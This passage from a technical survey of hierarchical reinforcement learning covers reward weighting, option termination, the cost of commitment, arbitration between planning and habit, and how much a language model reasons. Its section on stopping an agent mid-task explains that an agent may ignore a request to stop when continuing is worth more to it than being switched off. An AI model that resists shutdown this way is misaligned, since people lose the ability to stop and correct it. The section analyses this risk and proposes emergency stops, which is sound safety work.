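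Although safety was one of its objectives, the agent spent more time in the danger zone than the directly trained agent did (0.61 steps per game against 0.44), and its time there increased during training. Liu and colleagues argue that the risk is sometimes worth taking because batteries can lie inside the zone. Safety was useful to the high level only as far as it prolonged the game. With all the weight on safety, the agent spent only 0.24 steps in the zone but survived just 9.40 steps.

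The high level also sometimes gave energy nearly all the weight when there were no batteries left. Liu and colleagues trace this to a gap in the first stage of training. When energy has a high weight, the controller usually asks for help soon after taking the last battery, so it had little practice in the low-energy states that come later. Its poorly trained behaviour in those states happened to keep the agent alive, and the high level learned to use it. A high weight on energy in those states therefore doesn't mean the agent is looking for energy.

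Liu and colleagues list this as a risk of their method and suggest a minimum safety weight in certain conditions. This minimum protects people only if a high safety weight reliably produces safe behaviour in the states where it applies. The energy example shows that a weight can lose its usual effect where the low level has had little training.

### Five rewards in NetHack

The explorer's games last about 15 steps. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game that takes human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns to win. As far as they know, no artificial agent has won it.

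Their low-level controller can earn five rewards, for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, putting on better armour, eating, and gaining experience. The high-level controller sets a coefficient ρ for each reward, and the low level learns to maximise

ρ₁R₁ + ρ₂R₂ + … + ρ₅R₅

Each coefficient has three possible settings, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A continuous scale worked less well. The high level is rewarded for revealing the map. Matthews and colleagues did not use the game's official score as the reward because an agent can raise it indefinitely by killing weak monsters on the first level.

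The method extends Scalable Option Learning, an earlier system whose high level picks one reward at a time, so each reward has to produce sensible behaviour on its own. An agent rewarded only for eating won't make much progress through a dungeon, but a high level that can mix rewards could put some weight on food while the agent explores.

Matthews and colleagues justify the larger choice with a result by Fruit and Lazaric from 2017. When an agent acts only through a set of ready-made behaviours, its total shortfall over T steps has two parts:

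shortfall = (the cost of learning to choose among the behaviours) + T × (the best possible value − the best value the behaviours allow)

The first part is usually smaller than for an agent without a hierarchy, because the high level makes fewer decisions. The second part grows for as long as the agent plays. It comes from the same limitation as the loss in Liu and colleagues' proof. Mixing the rewards can reduce it without writing new rewards.

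The researchers trained each system for 40 billion steps, with five runs per system. They compared their new system with Scalable Option Learning, PPO (a standard learning method without a hierarchy), and PPO with extra rewards at fixed strengths. The new system learned more slowly at first, overtook the others at around 5 billion steps and finished with the highest score.

The places the agents visited show how they played to get their scores. A side branch called the Gnomish Mines leaves the main dungeon on level 2, 3 or 4. Plain PPO entered it in fewer than half of its games, probably because it kept descending and never went back to look for an entrance it had missed. Both versions of PPO rarely found the Oracle, a character further down the main dungeon, while Scalable Option Learning reached her often in some training runs and seldom in others. Only the new system did well in both branches.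 It also found a third area, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent, though in only a few per cent of games. The entrance to Sokoban is a staircase leading up, so an agent that only descends will miss it.

Matthews and colleagues' comparison with fixed reward strengths is weaker than the one in the fruit game, where Liu and colleagues tried 11 fixed weightings of two objectives. Matthews and colleagues tried each extra reward separately and then all of them together, because testing all 81 combinations on their list would have taken too much computing. One of the combinations they left out may work better than those they tested.

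### Exploration or foresight?

Researchers often defend hierarchy by arguing that a high level can plan further ahead. Matthews and colleagues tested this by changing the discount factor, γ. An agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps and 0.9995 to about 2,000.

In training runs of 8 billion steps, plain PPO improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995 and collapsed at higher values, so looking further ahead helps in NetHack up to a point. Changing the high level's discount factor in the new system made little difference, and even with a value close to 0.99, the system beat PPO at 0.9995.

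In another test, the researchers started with rewards for revealing the map and for going up, then added rewards for food, armour and experience one at a time. As they added rewards, the new system's score generally rose, while Scalable Option Learning's fell. Matthews and colleagues conclude that hierarchy probably helped by improving exploration. They describe their system as a way to tune bonus rewards automatically, including in the middle of a game.

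The discount test is good evidence that the high level didn't need to look far ahead. It is weaker evidence about the whole system, because the low level's discount factor stayed at 0.999 throughout, a horizon of about 1,000 steps. The evidence for exploration is also indirect, because higher scores could have two causes. A larger choice of rewards might help the agent find new places, or it might simply let it behave better in places it already knows, for example by eating before it starves.

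### What the designers still supplied

As with the explorer, people chose the NetHack agent's objectives and top-level reward. Its schedule is less fixed than the explorer's because its high level chooses how long each combination of coefficients lasts.

Liu and colleagues finished training the low level before they trained the high level, so a given weighting always produced the same behaviour while the high level learned. In the NetHack agent, both levels learn together, so the low level's response to a set of coefficients can change during training. Joint training also lets the low level practise in the parts of the dungeon that the high level leads it to. Training the explorer's two levels together might have prevented its trouble with unfamiliar low-energy states.

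Matthews and colleagues also had to put their rewards on a common scale, so they multiplied the reward for each point of armour by 250, for going up a level by 100, for experience by 4 and for food by 0.1. These multipliers determine much of the rewards' relative weight before learning begins. With only three settings per coefficient, the high level can turn a reward off or weaken it, but it can't make food count a hundred times more than the designers expected.

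It is also harder to tell what the NetHack agent's high level learned. Matthews and colleagues report how far the agent got in the dungeon, but not which coefficients the high level chose in which situations, so it is unclear whether it raises the weight on food when the agent is hungry. The explorer's weights can at least be matched with the number of batteries left.

### Ranking sub-goals by their causal effect

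An agent can also learn how important a sub-goal is by measuring how much achieving it helps with the final goal. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to decide what an agent should explore next during training, but not to set weights when the agent acts.

In the introductory example, an agent playing a craftsman has to make a pickaxe and receives no reward until it succeeds. It knows that wood, stone and pickaxes exist, but not that a pickaxe requires both wood and stone. The agent first learns to collect the two materials. It then selects one, say stone, obtains it repeatedly and observes what becomes possible. Stone alone makes nothing new possible. When the agent adds wood, it can make a pickaxe, so it records both materials as requirements and practises making pickaxes.

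With three items, the order of these experiments hardly matters. In a game with dozens of items, many of them irrelevant, an agent that selects at random can waste most of its training. Khorasani and colleagues therefore rank the sub-goals that the agent can already achieve by their *expected causal effect*:

effect of i = E[final goal | the agent is made to achieve i] − E[final goal | the agent is prevented from achieving i]

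Here E[final goal] is the probability of reaching the final goal a set number of steps later. Suppose an agent with wood makes a pickaxe in 30% of trials, and an agent without wood never does. Wood then has an effect of 0.3. If picking a flower makes no difference, its effect is 0 and the agent leaves flowers for later. The definition uses forced success and failure because observed correlations can be misleading. For example, a skilled player may pick more flowers and also make more pickaxes, even though the flowers contribute nothing.

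This ranking works best when each sub-goal needs all of its requirements. When any one requirement is enough, Khorasani and colleagues recommend instead selecting the sub-goal on the route to the final goal that is estimated to need the least training. They prove that if n sub-goals form a tree in which each one leads to b others, the training needed grows at least as fast as n²b with random selection, but no faster than b(log n)² with ranked selection. In their model of more complex networks, the guaranteed reduction in training is smaller, and it disappears as the links become denser.

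These proofs assume that the agent identifies the links between sub-goals correctly. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, its map of the links contained 12.3 errors on average, about half of them missing links and half false ones. An older method made 19.8. Despite the errors, the agent learned faster than the earlier methods the researchers tested. A version that selected sub-goals at random also beat those methods, so the ranking accounts for only part of the improvement.

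Khorasani and colleagues assume that a sub-goal stays achieved once the agent has achieved it. That assumption suits getting a tool or learning a skill, but not charging a battery, which runs down again. Their ranking could show that a robot must learn to charge before it can clean a whole house, but the robot would need another rule to decide when to stop cleaning and recharge.

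## How does control pass between levels, and when is it taken back?

A rule for when a robot should stop cleaning and recharge has to end the current behaviour and determine which part of the controller acts next. Most work on this problem starts from the *options framework*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in 1999.

### One call and one return

An option ω has three parts:

- an *initiation set* I_ω, the states in which the option may start
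- a policy π_ω, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a *termination function* β_ω(s), the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s

Suppose a robot has an option for driving to its dock. The option can start anywhere on the same floor as the dock, and its policy steers the wheels. Its termination function is 1 at the dock, 0.2 in front of a closed door and 0 everywhere else.

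In the usual arrangement, *call and return*, the high-level controller observes the state and picks an option that may start there, in this case driving to the dock. The option's policy then chooses every action until the option ends. After each step, the robot looks up the termination function for its new state. In an open corridor, the option always continues. In front of a closed door, it has a one-in-five chance of ending at each step, so the robot gives up after five steps on average. When the option ends, the controller observes the new state and picks again.

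The high level treats the whole trip as one decision. If the trip takes k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expected total of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of choosing afresh in s′. With γ = 0.9, a 12-step trip that earns nothing on the way to a dock where V is 10 has a value of 0.9¹² × 10, or about 2.8. The technical term for a decision problem whose steps vary in length like this is *semi-Markov*.

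### When interrupting pays

Under call and return, the high level cannot react to anything until the option ends. Suppose the robot is driving to its dock when somebody opens the door to a room full of cans. Continuing to the dock is now worth 6 and choosing again is worth 8, so the robot would do better to interrupt the trip.

Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that this reasoning holds in general. Let Q(s, ω) be the value of continuing option ω in state s, and let V(s) be the value of letting the high level choose again there. Their interruption theorem concerns an agent that keeps its high-level policy and its options, but also ends an option whenever

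Q(s, ω) < V(s)

The new agent's value is at least as high as the old one's in every state, and strictly higher in any state from which the agent has some chance of making such an interruption. The agent needs no further training for this, because it already has both values. The 8 is calculated as if the robot will run all its later options to their ends, so switching once gains 2, and any later interruptions can only add to that.

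The theorem requires that the high level's choice depend only on the current state and that both values be correct for the policy it follows. V(s) is an average over the options the high level would pick. If it would pick the room with the cans half the time and the dock otherwise, a fresh choice is worth 7, which is still enough to justify interrupting. Real agents work with estimates, which can be wrong. If the true value of the cans is 5, the robot gives up an option worth 6 for one worth 5. Such mistakes are likely to be common, because an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick options it overrates.

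The theorem also assumes that making a decision doesn't reduce the reward. Suppose each new decision reduces it by 3, perhaps because the robot stands still while it plans, and suppose both values already include the reductions from later decisions. Switching is then worth 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 from continuing, so the robot should carry on to the dock. Any reduction above 2 would lead to the same choice.

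### Learning when an option should end

In the theorem, somebody has already supplied the options. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2017), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, had the agent learn the options' policies and termination functions together with the high level's values, all from the reward for the task. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, restate the method's updates. After each step, the estimate Q(s, ω) moves towards

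r + γ[(1 − β_ω(s′)) Q(s′, ω) + β_ω(s′) max Q(s′, ω′)]

where the maximum runs over all options ω′. The bracket mixes the value of continuing with the value of the best fresh choice, in proportion to the chance that the option ends. With values of 6 and 8 and a termination probability of 0.25, it comes to 6.5. Raising the probability to 0.35 would bring it to 6.7.

The termination function has adjustable parameters ϑ, and training changes them in proportion to

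−(∂β_ω(s)/∂ϑ) × (Q(s, ω) − V(s))

The first factor is how the termination probability responds to a small change in the parameters. The second is the option's advantage over a fresh choice. The update makes the option more likely to end in states where it is worth less than a fresh choice, and less likely to end where it is worth more. In the example the advantage is 6 − 8 = −2, so the termination probability rises. Option-critic therefore learns the interruption theorem's rule gradually instead of applying it immediately.

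This update tends to shrink options to single steps. When the high level always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest option value, so no option can have a positive advantage. The update therefore leaves the best option's termination probability unchanged and raises that of every other option. If two options are nearly equal and noise keeps changing which one looks better, both termination probabilities keep rising. Eventually the high level chooses at every step, and the options no longer last long enough to help the agent explore.

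One option can also take over the whole task. All the options learn from the same reward, so nothing requires them to differ. If one improves early, the agent picks it more often, so it gets more training and improves further while the others fall behind. This doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's reward, since, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy. But the agent then works like one without a hierarchy, and its other options go unused.

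Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*, countered the shrinking with a *deliberation cost*, a charge η for ending an option. The second factor in the update becomes

Q(s, ω) − V(s) + η

With η = 3, the example gives −2 + 3 = 1, so the option becomes less likely to end. With η = 1, it gives −1, and the option still becomes more likely to end. The designer has to choose η in the same units as the reward, and a very high deliberation cost tends to make a single option run for the whole task.

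Later work changed other parts of the method. In *The Termination Critic* (2019), Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues trained options to end in predictable states, so that termination no longer depended on which option looked best at the moment. In *Flexible Option Learning* (2021), Klissarov and Precup let several options learn from the same step of experience, so rarely chosen options still get some training. Liu and Jing object that changing an option's termination function also changes the task the option has to learn. They suggest leaving that function alone and applying option-critic's gradient to a separate interruption rule.

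*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that option-critic helped mainly when agents moved to new tasks, and that it did not clearly beat an agent without a hierarchy on the original task.

### Choosing a duration in advance

In Scalable Option Learning, the system that Matthews and colleagues extended for their NetHack agent, the high level picks both an option and how long it will run: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. The system has no learned termination function. The high level's reward is the total task reward over those steps, so a longer duration collects more reward per decision but delays the next chance to change course.

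Henaff and colleagues argue that this design avoids the collapse to single steps. If the best plan in some state is to fight for 16 steps, then one call of 16 steps, two of 8 and four of 4 all earn the same reward, apart from discounting. Training also gives the high level a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which encourages it to use all these durations. This argument applies only when the durations earn the same reward. If switching options partway would increase the reward, shorter durations earn more, and the high level should learn to prefer them. Henaff and colleagues saw no collapse in their experiments and report that the high level adapted its durations to the task and to the option.

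One test of Scalable Option Learning shows why long commitments can help. In a game built from NetHack's rules, the agent has to destroy a horde of zombies that is too large to fight at once. It can retreat to a temple, where it recovers about one hit point every 10 steps, so a full recovery can take more than 100 steps and earns no points. A high level that chose at every step would have to pick healing a hundred times in a row before there was any benefit. If the high level also chooses how long to commit, a single choice of 128 steps can cover the whole recovery. The other methods levelled off at about five zombies, while Scalable Option Learning kept improving.

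A second game tests whether the agent can stop in time. The agent has 40 steps to collect gold pieces, worth 1 point each, and can leave by a staircase for 20 points. Agents that only collected gold or only left scored 20. The best plan, collecting eight pieces and then returning to the staircase, scores 28. Scalable Option Learning came close to that score.

These gains depended on the options having useful rewards of their own, as well as on timing. In NetHack itself, a hierarchical agent trained only on the game's score did no better than agents without a hierarchy.

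Speed was another reason to replace option-critic. On the same hardware, a public version of it processed 75 steps of NetHack per second, compared with 43,000 for Scalable Option Learning and 50,000 for an agent without a hierarchy. Henaff and colleagues trained for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks. Option-critic would have needed more than 12 years, so they left it out of the NetHack comparison, and the results don't show whether learned termination would do worse given the same amount of training. They did test Klissarov and Precup's method in a simulated maze that needs far less training. In the harder layout, that method never reached the goal, while Scalable Option Learning succeeded about 70% of the time.

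With a fixed duration, control returns to the high level only when the steps run out or the game ends. If the high level picks 128 steps of fighting and the agent is close to death after 10, the high level can't switch to retreating for another 118 steps. It can only guard against this by learning to pick short durations where danger is likely.

### Choosing afresh at every step

*Offline* agents learn only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) report in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that hierarchical agents of this kind typically pick a new option at every step. The high level uses the state and the final goal to pick an option ω, such as a nearby waypoint. The low level uses the state and ω to pick one action, and then the high level picks again. Such an agent needs no termination function because every option lasts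 one step.

An agent can benefit from planning in long jumps without committing itself to finish them. The low level only has to make progress towards ω, without working out how an action now affects a distant goal, and the high level can reason in jumps of several steps. In Wibault and colleagues' analysis, a flat agent's error for a given amount of data grows with 1/(1 − γ)^1.5. If each jump covers n steps, the high level's error grows with 1/(1 − γⁿ)^1.5. With γ = 0.99 and jumps of 10 steps, this factor falls from 1,000 to about 34, although the low level adds an error of its own.

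The agent risks wavering. If a delivery robot is midway between two customers, for example, small errors in its estimates could send it a step towards one and then a step back towards the other. A deliberation cost or a minimum duration would prevent this.

### What commitment costs

Liu and Jing measure what an agent loses by committing to its options. They compare *semi-Markov execution*, in which each option runs until its termination rule ends it, with *Markov execution*, in which the high level chooses again at every step. An agent can use either when it learns and either when it acts, which gives four combinations.

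In one worked example, an agent has to reach a goal on a small grid in as few steps as possible. Its high level can only pick sub-goals exactly five squares away. On the route up the left side, one square has a 50% chance of throwing the agent two squares forward. The first sub-goal is one square beyond that square, so a throw carries the agent past it. An agent that commits to its sub-goal then walks back to reach it, so it needs 12 steps whether or not it is thrown. An agent that may choose a new sub-goal at every step carries on from where it landed and finishes in 10, which brings its average down to 11.

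The right-hand side has a special square with a 50% chance of throwing the agent most of the way to the goal. An agent trained to choose at every step goes there and, if nothing happens, steps off the square and back on until it is thrown. It finishes in 8 steps on average. If the same agent has to commit to its sub-goals, it needs 14, because the throw carries it four squares past its first sub-goal and it has to walk back.

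| | Commits when acting | Chooses at every step when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to commit | 12 steps | 11 steps |
| Trained to choose at every step | 14 steps | 8 steps |

The interruption theorem accounts for the step saved in the top row. The other three saved steps come from training the high level for the way it will act. To step back onto the special square, the trained agent picks a sub-goal it has no use for on the far side of the grid, then drops it one step later.

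Liu and Jing prove that the ordering in this example (8, 11, 12, 14) holds for every two-level hierarchy, though some of the values can be equal. The proof compares the best possible high-level policies with everything below them fixed. It does not cover agents that are still learning, and it includes no penalty for making decisions.

Counting decisions as well as steps can change the ranking. Suppose each decision in the grid counts as one extra step. The agent that commits makes 3 decisions, for a total of 15. The agent that chooses at every step makes 8 on average, for a total of 16. An agent that commits but interrupts itself after a lucky throw would need 11 steps and 3 decisions, for a total of 14, if noticing the throw adds nothing. So when decisions add substantially to the total, it can be best to interrupt only when something unexpected happens.

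Liu and Jing trained option-critic agents to cross a grid of four rooms with random disturbances. The results below show the average number of steps to the goal for agents with eight options, in a version where a move sometimes lands the agent on a random square.

| Chance of a random jump | Commits | Same agent, chooses at every step | Trained for choosing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 86.2 | 68.5 | 45.1 |
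| 1/3 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |
| 1/2 | 144.6 | 126.1 | 89.2 |

The averages followed the same order in all 12 settings they tried, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between agents. The agents in the last column still committed to their options while they gathered experience. Only the high level's value updates assumed that it would choose again after each step:

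r + γ max Q(s′, ω′)

Agents that chose at every step from the start of training learned less well than agents that committed to their choices. Commitment therefore helped agents explore, though it slowed them once they had learned.

Choosing at every step helped less in most tests with simulated robots. When goal-seeking robots trained to commit to each choice instead chose again at every step, their success rate rose from 49% to 72% in one randomised task, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points in three others. For a simulated running robot, further training with a new choice at every step raised the average score by 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight, well within the variation between runs.

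### Three or more levels

A deeper hierarchy needs a rule for when tasks at several levels are interrupted at once. In Liu and Jing's framework, the highest interruption takes effect. Suppose a house robot's top level has chosen to clean the kitchen, and the kitchen level has chosen to pick up a can. At each step, the kitchen task has a 10% chance of interruption and the can task has a 50% chance. Control returns to the top level with probability 0.1, whether or not the can task is also interrupted. It returns to the kitchen level with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and otherwise the robot carries on with the can.

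With more than two levels, choosing again from the top can make things worse. The top level can choose the kitchen task but not the tasks within it, which the kitchen level chooses according to its own reward. If the kitchen level would now choose to sweep, the robot leaves the can, even if picking it up would better serve the top level's goal. Liu and Jing prove that this cannot happen if the top level's policy is optimal and every task open to a lower level is also open to the top level.

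### Stopping an agent in mid-task

A person may need to stop an agent halfway through an option. If the request reaches the agent only as new information for its high level, the person has to wait until that level regains control.

With a learned termination function, that wait has no upper limit. An option that ends with probability 0.01 at each step lasts 100 steps on average, and more than 200 steps about 13% of the time. A deliberation cost makes such options last even longer. Scalable Option Learning limits the wait to 128 steps, and a designer can lower the limit by removing the longest durations. But a limit on steps may still allow a long wait in game time. Matthews and colleagues report that their NetHack agent learned a three-key command that makes its character wait and heal for 99 turns, so 128 key presses could cover more than 4,000 turns.

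An agent that chooses at every step can obey a request to stop within one step, but only if its high level chooses to stop. The interruption theorem provides no reason for that choice. If continuing is worth 6 and being switched off is worth 0, an agent that interrupts only for something better will continue. Giving precedence to the highest interruption doesn't solve this, because nothing can interrupt the top level in Liu and Jing's framework. The only thing above it is an external task that starts the agent and waits for it to finish.

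Stopping a robot partway through a task can also be dangerous. An initiation set can prevent an option from starting where it would be unsafe, but Matthews and colleagues let every option start in any state. A robot built that way could be told to recharge while carrying a pan of hot oil down the stairs, and cutting its power would be no safer. Such a robot needs a stopping behaviour that works from any state and a connection to the motors that bypasses the learned levels, like the emergency stop that Brooks kept in his robot's lowest layer.

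## How does an agent learn when to deliberate and when to act from habit?

An agent that chooses again at every step can react quickly, but each choice takes time and computation, and how much depends on the way it chooses. A robot can work out the consequences of each action before it moves, or it can look up a value stored on earlier trips. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. The matching terms in reinforcement learning are *model-based* and *model-free*, where a *model* is the agent's predictions about what each action leads to.

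### Planning and stored values

Suppose a robot's model predicts that turning left will get it to its dock 90% of the time, and that charging is worth 10. If we ignore discounting, turning left is worth 9. A robot without a model might store the same 9 in a table, with no record of where the number came from.

Now the robot sees somebody unplug the dock. The planning robot sets the value of charging there to 0, and the value of turning left immediately drops to 0. The stored value of 9 doesn't change until the robot has driven to the unplugged dock and failed to charge. If each failure moves the value a tenth of the way towards 0, it takes seven failed trips to bring it below 4.5.

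Longer routes make this worse because the learning signal in a standard model-free method spreads back only gradually from the reward to the states before it (Jensen, 2023, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*).

Planning can also give poor estimates. With four actions per step, there are more than a million sequences of ten actions, so a planner has to skip most of them and may miss the best one. Its model of the environment can be wrong too. Since either planning or habit can give the better estimate, an agent that has both needs a rule for when they disagree.

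### Trusting the less uncertain system

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed a rule for when to deliberate and when to act from habit, to explain a series of experiments with rats. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, for example by pairing them with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever. They deliver no food during this test, so the rats can't learn anything new from it.

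After moderate training, the rats press much less for food they no longer want, as a planner would. After extensive training, they keep pressing. But rats that have learned two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to the change in a food's value even after long training. The last action before the food, entering the tray, also stays sensitive, although Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence for this is weaker.

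Damage to particular brain areas can remove either pattern. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keep behaving like planners after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, behave habitually even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues therefore modelled two separate learners, a planner and a store of values. Each estimates the chance that an action will lead to a reward, and also the variance of that estimate, which measures how unsure the learner is. The estimate with the smaller variance counts:

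Q(s, a) = Q_plan(s, a) if Var_plan < Var_habit, and Q_habit(s, a) otherwise

Suppose the planner estimates the chance of a reward at 0.2, with a variance of 0.02, and the stored value is 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. The rat acts on the stored value because the choice depends only on which estimate has the lower variance. It would do the same if the stored value were lower than the planner's estimate.

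The planner starts with an advantage because it applies each new experience to every state. But each further step of search adds error, which Daw and colleagues represent as noise. Looking up a stored value adds none, so with enough training the habit system's estimates become more certain than the planner's. The lever is two steps from the food and the tray only one, so the planner's estimate for the lever contains more noise, and pressing the lever becomes a habit while entering the tray doesn't. With two actions and two foods, the rat's experience is spread more thinly, which hurts the habit system more because it learns more slowly.

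Simulations of this model reproduced all four patterns. The result is less impressive than a precise fit would be, because the researchers aimed only for a qualitative match and the difference between the lever and the tray depends on the noise they assumed. The model's main achievement is explaining the effects of training, complexity and distance from the reward with a single rule.

The rule does not fully explain how an agent could save effort. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* points out that both systems have to finish their calculations before the comparison. A robot built this way would plan every action in full and then, in familiar situations, discard the plan. Daw and colleagues suggest an arrangement that takes less effort, in which the agent searches a few steps ahead and uses stored values for everything beyond. At each stage, it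 compares the likely effort of searching further with the expected gain in accuracy.

### Looking for the arbitrator in people

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, looked for a similar mechanism in the human brain. Their participants collected coloured coins while a scanner recorded their brain activity. On some trials, only coins that matched a coloured box earned money, while on others a white box accepted any coin. Changing the box works like making the rats' food unattractive, since a coin that paid well a moment ago may now be worth nothing. A planner can adjust to this immediately.

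In this account, the arbitrator tracks how reliable each system's recent predictions have been. The planner makes an error when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and the habitual system makes one when the reward is higher or lower than it predicted. The more reliable system gets more weight, so control is a matter of degree:

Q(s, a) = w Q_plan(s, a) + (1 − w) Q_habit(s, a)

If the planner assigns an action a value of 2, the habitual system assigns it 9, and the planner's weight w is 0.7, the combined value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. Tracking past errors takes less computation than tracking the full uncertainty of a plan.

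Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* reports that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex reflected these reliabilities. Lee and colleagues suggest that the arbitrator adjusts the habitual system when planning should be in charge, which would mean that people deliberate partly by holding habits back.

Later work supports a role for the first of these areas. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) found the reliability signals there again, and activity followed the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time. Scans can only show that activity and reliability are correlated. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration* provides stronger evidence because it changed the activity, by applying a weak current to a region of the left ventrolateral prefrontal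 cortex that earlier work had linked to reliability. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted control between planning and habit in opposite directions.

In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted a different prefrontal region. Disrupting the right side made people rely more on habit, while disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. This shows that planning needs the region, but the region could be doing the planning itself rather than controlling whether people plan or act from habit.

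The idea that habit and deliberation come from two separate systems is less certain. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, expected a signal in the ventral striatum to reflect only model-free learning. It reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* argues that habit and deliberation may both come from one system that weighs costs against benefits. A Caltech thesis by Ding responds to doubts that a model-free system exists, and reports signals of both kinds in a large group of participants. Those signals don't rule out a single system, because one system could produce both.

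An engineer can use the distinction whichever view of the brain is correct, because an artificial agent's planner and store of habits can be separate programs.

### Turning plans into skills

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent whose plans gradually become habits. The agent plays a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals such as collecting wood, placing a table and making a pickaxe. The high level is Mistral 7B, a language model that reads a description of the scene and picks a skill. The low level is a network less than a thousandth of that size, which receives a small image and carries out the skill one action at a time. A skill runs until it succeeds or reaches 64 steps.

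At first, the high level can choose only single actions such as "move left". If it manages to place a table after a long series of choices, the agent stores the whole sequence of actions under the name "place table", and each part under the name of the skill that produced it. The low level trains on both until it can place a table without help. Carta and colleagues call this *compilation*. "Place table" then becomes a skill the high level can use to reach harder goals, such as making a pickaxe.

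A separate estimator controls which skills the high level can choose from. It predicts how likely the low level is to complete each skill from the current state, and the agent offers the skill to the high level with that probability. Every skill has a small minimum probability, so the agent keeps practising the weak ones. This resembles arbitration by reliability, since the agent acts from habit where habit is likely to work. The estimator is built on a language model, so the agent saves computation mainly by making fewer high-level decisions.

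The high level also has to pay for its decisions. It learns to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γ_HL R₁ + γ_HL² R₂ + …, with γ_HL = γᶜ

where R_k is the reward earned while the skill from decision k is running, and c is the cost of a decision, measured in steps. The deliberation cost in option-critic discourages an agent from ending its options in a similar way. With γ = 0.99 and c = 5, each further decision multiplies the final reward by about 0.95. The first decision is free in this formula, so a reward that takes ten decisions counts 0.64 and a reward that takes one counts in full. If the first decision were charged too, the figures would be 0.61 and 0.95.

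These figures leave out the length of the skills. R_k is also discounted, but that discounting restarts with each decision, so only the steps of the last skill reduce the final reward. If a reward comes at the end of ten skills of 4 steps each, it is discounted to 0.62. A single compiled skill of 40 steps does better, at 0.68. With skills of 8 steps, the ten decisions give 0.59 and the compiled skill of 80 steps gives only 0.45. A cost of 5 steps therefore favours the compiled skill only if the skills it replaces are shorter than about 5 steps, or if it finds a quicker route.

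During training, the high level moved towards compiled skills. At first, it called "go to tree" about ten times per attempt because the low level often failed. By 25,000 high-level steps, it could collect wood by calling the single skill "collect wood". The formula alone may not explain this shift, since one reliable call is also easier to learn than a long chain of calls.

Carta and colleagues compared HERAKLES with three other agents after 250,000 steps in the game, using a score that gives extra weight to hard goals. HERAKLES scored 39.1. BOSS, in which a fixed language model combines skills from a pretrained library, scored 27.6. POAD, in which the same kind of language model chooses single actions without skills, scored 23.6, and an older hierarchical method called FuN scored 7.8. The other agents learned the easy goals faster but then made little progress.

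Compiled skills helped most when the agent had to repeat them. HERAKLES collected four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts, compared with 55% for BOSS and 7% for POAD, although none of them had trained on that goal. POAD did better at making a wooden pickaxe, with 75% compared with 47% for HERAKLES. The overall lead also calls for some caution because each method had only five training runs. In a separate test in the appendix, the full system scores about 15 after the same number of steps, a difference that Carta and colleagues don't explain.

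### Deciding how long to reason

People seem to adjust how much they plan to what planning earns them. In the two experiments of *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, participants planned more when planning was more accurate than habit. A language model has a similar choice if it can either answer at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first. A designer can train it to choose by rewarding correct answers and charging for length:

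reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − c × (thousands of tokens written)

where a token is a word or part of a word.

Suppose that c is 0.01 per thousand tokens, so reasoning for 8,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.08. On easy questions, the model is right 95% of the time if it answers at once and 97% if it reasons first. On hard questions, the figures are 30% and 80%. If we ignore the few tokens in a short answer, the average reward on easy questions is 0.95 for answering at once and 0.89 for reasoning first. On hard questions, the averages are 0.30 and 0.72, so the model should learn to reason only about the hard ones.

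If nine questions in ten are easy, this saves about 90% of the tokens and lowers accuracy from 95.3% to 93.5%. But the model has to recognise a hard question before it has reasoned about it. If it mistakes half the hard questions for easy ones, its overall accuracy drops only to 91%, while its accuracy on hard questions drops from 80% to 55%. An average over many easy questions can therefore hide poor judgement about when to think. The size of the token penalty also matters. At 0.07 per thousand tokens, the penalty for reasoning is 0.56, and the model gets more reward by guessing at the hard questions too.

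### What a habit leaves out

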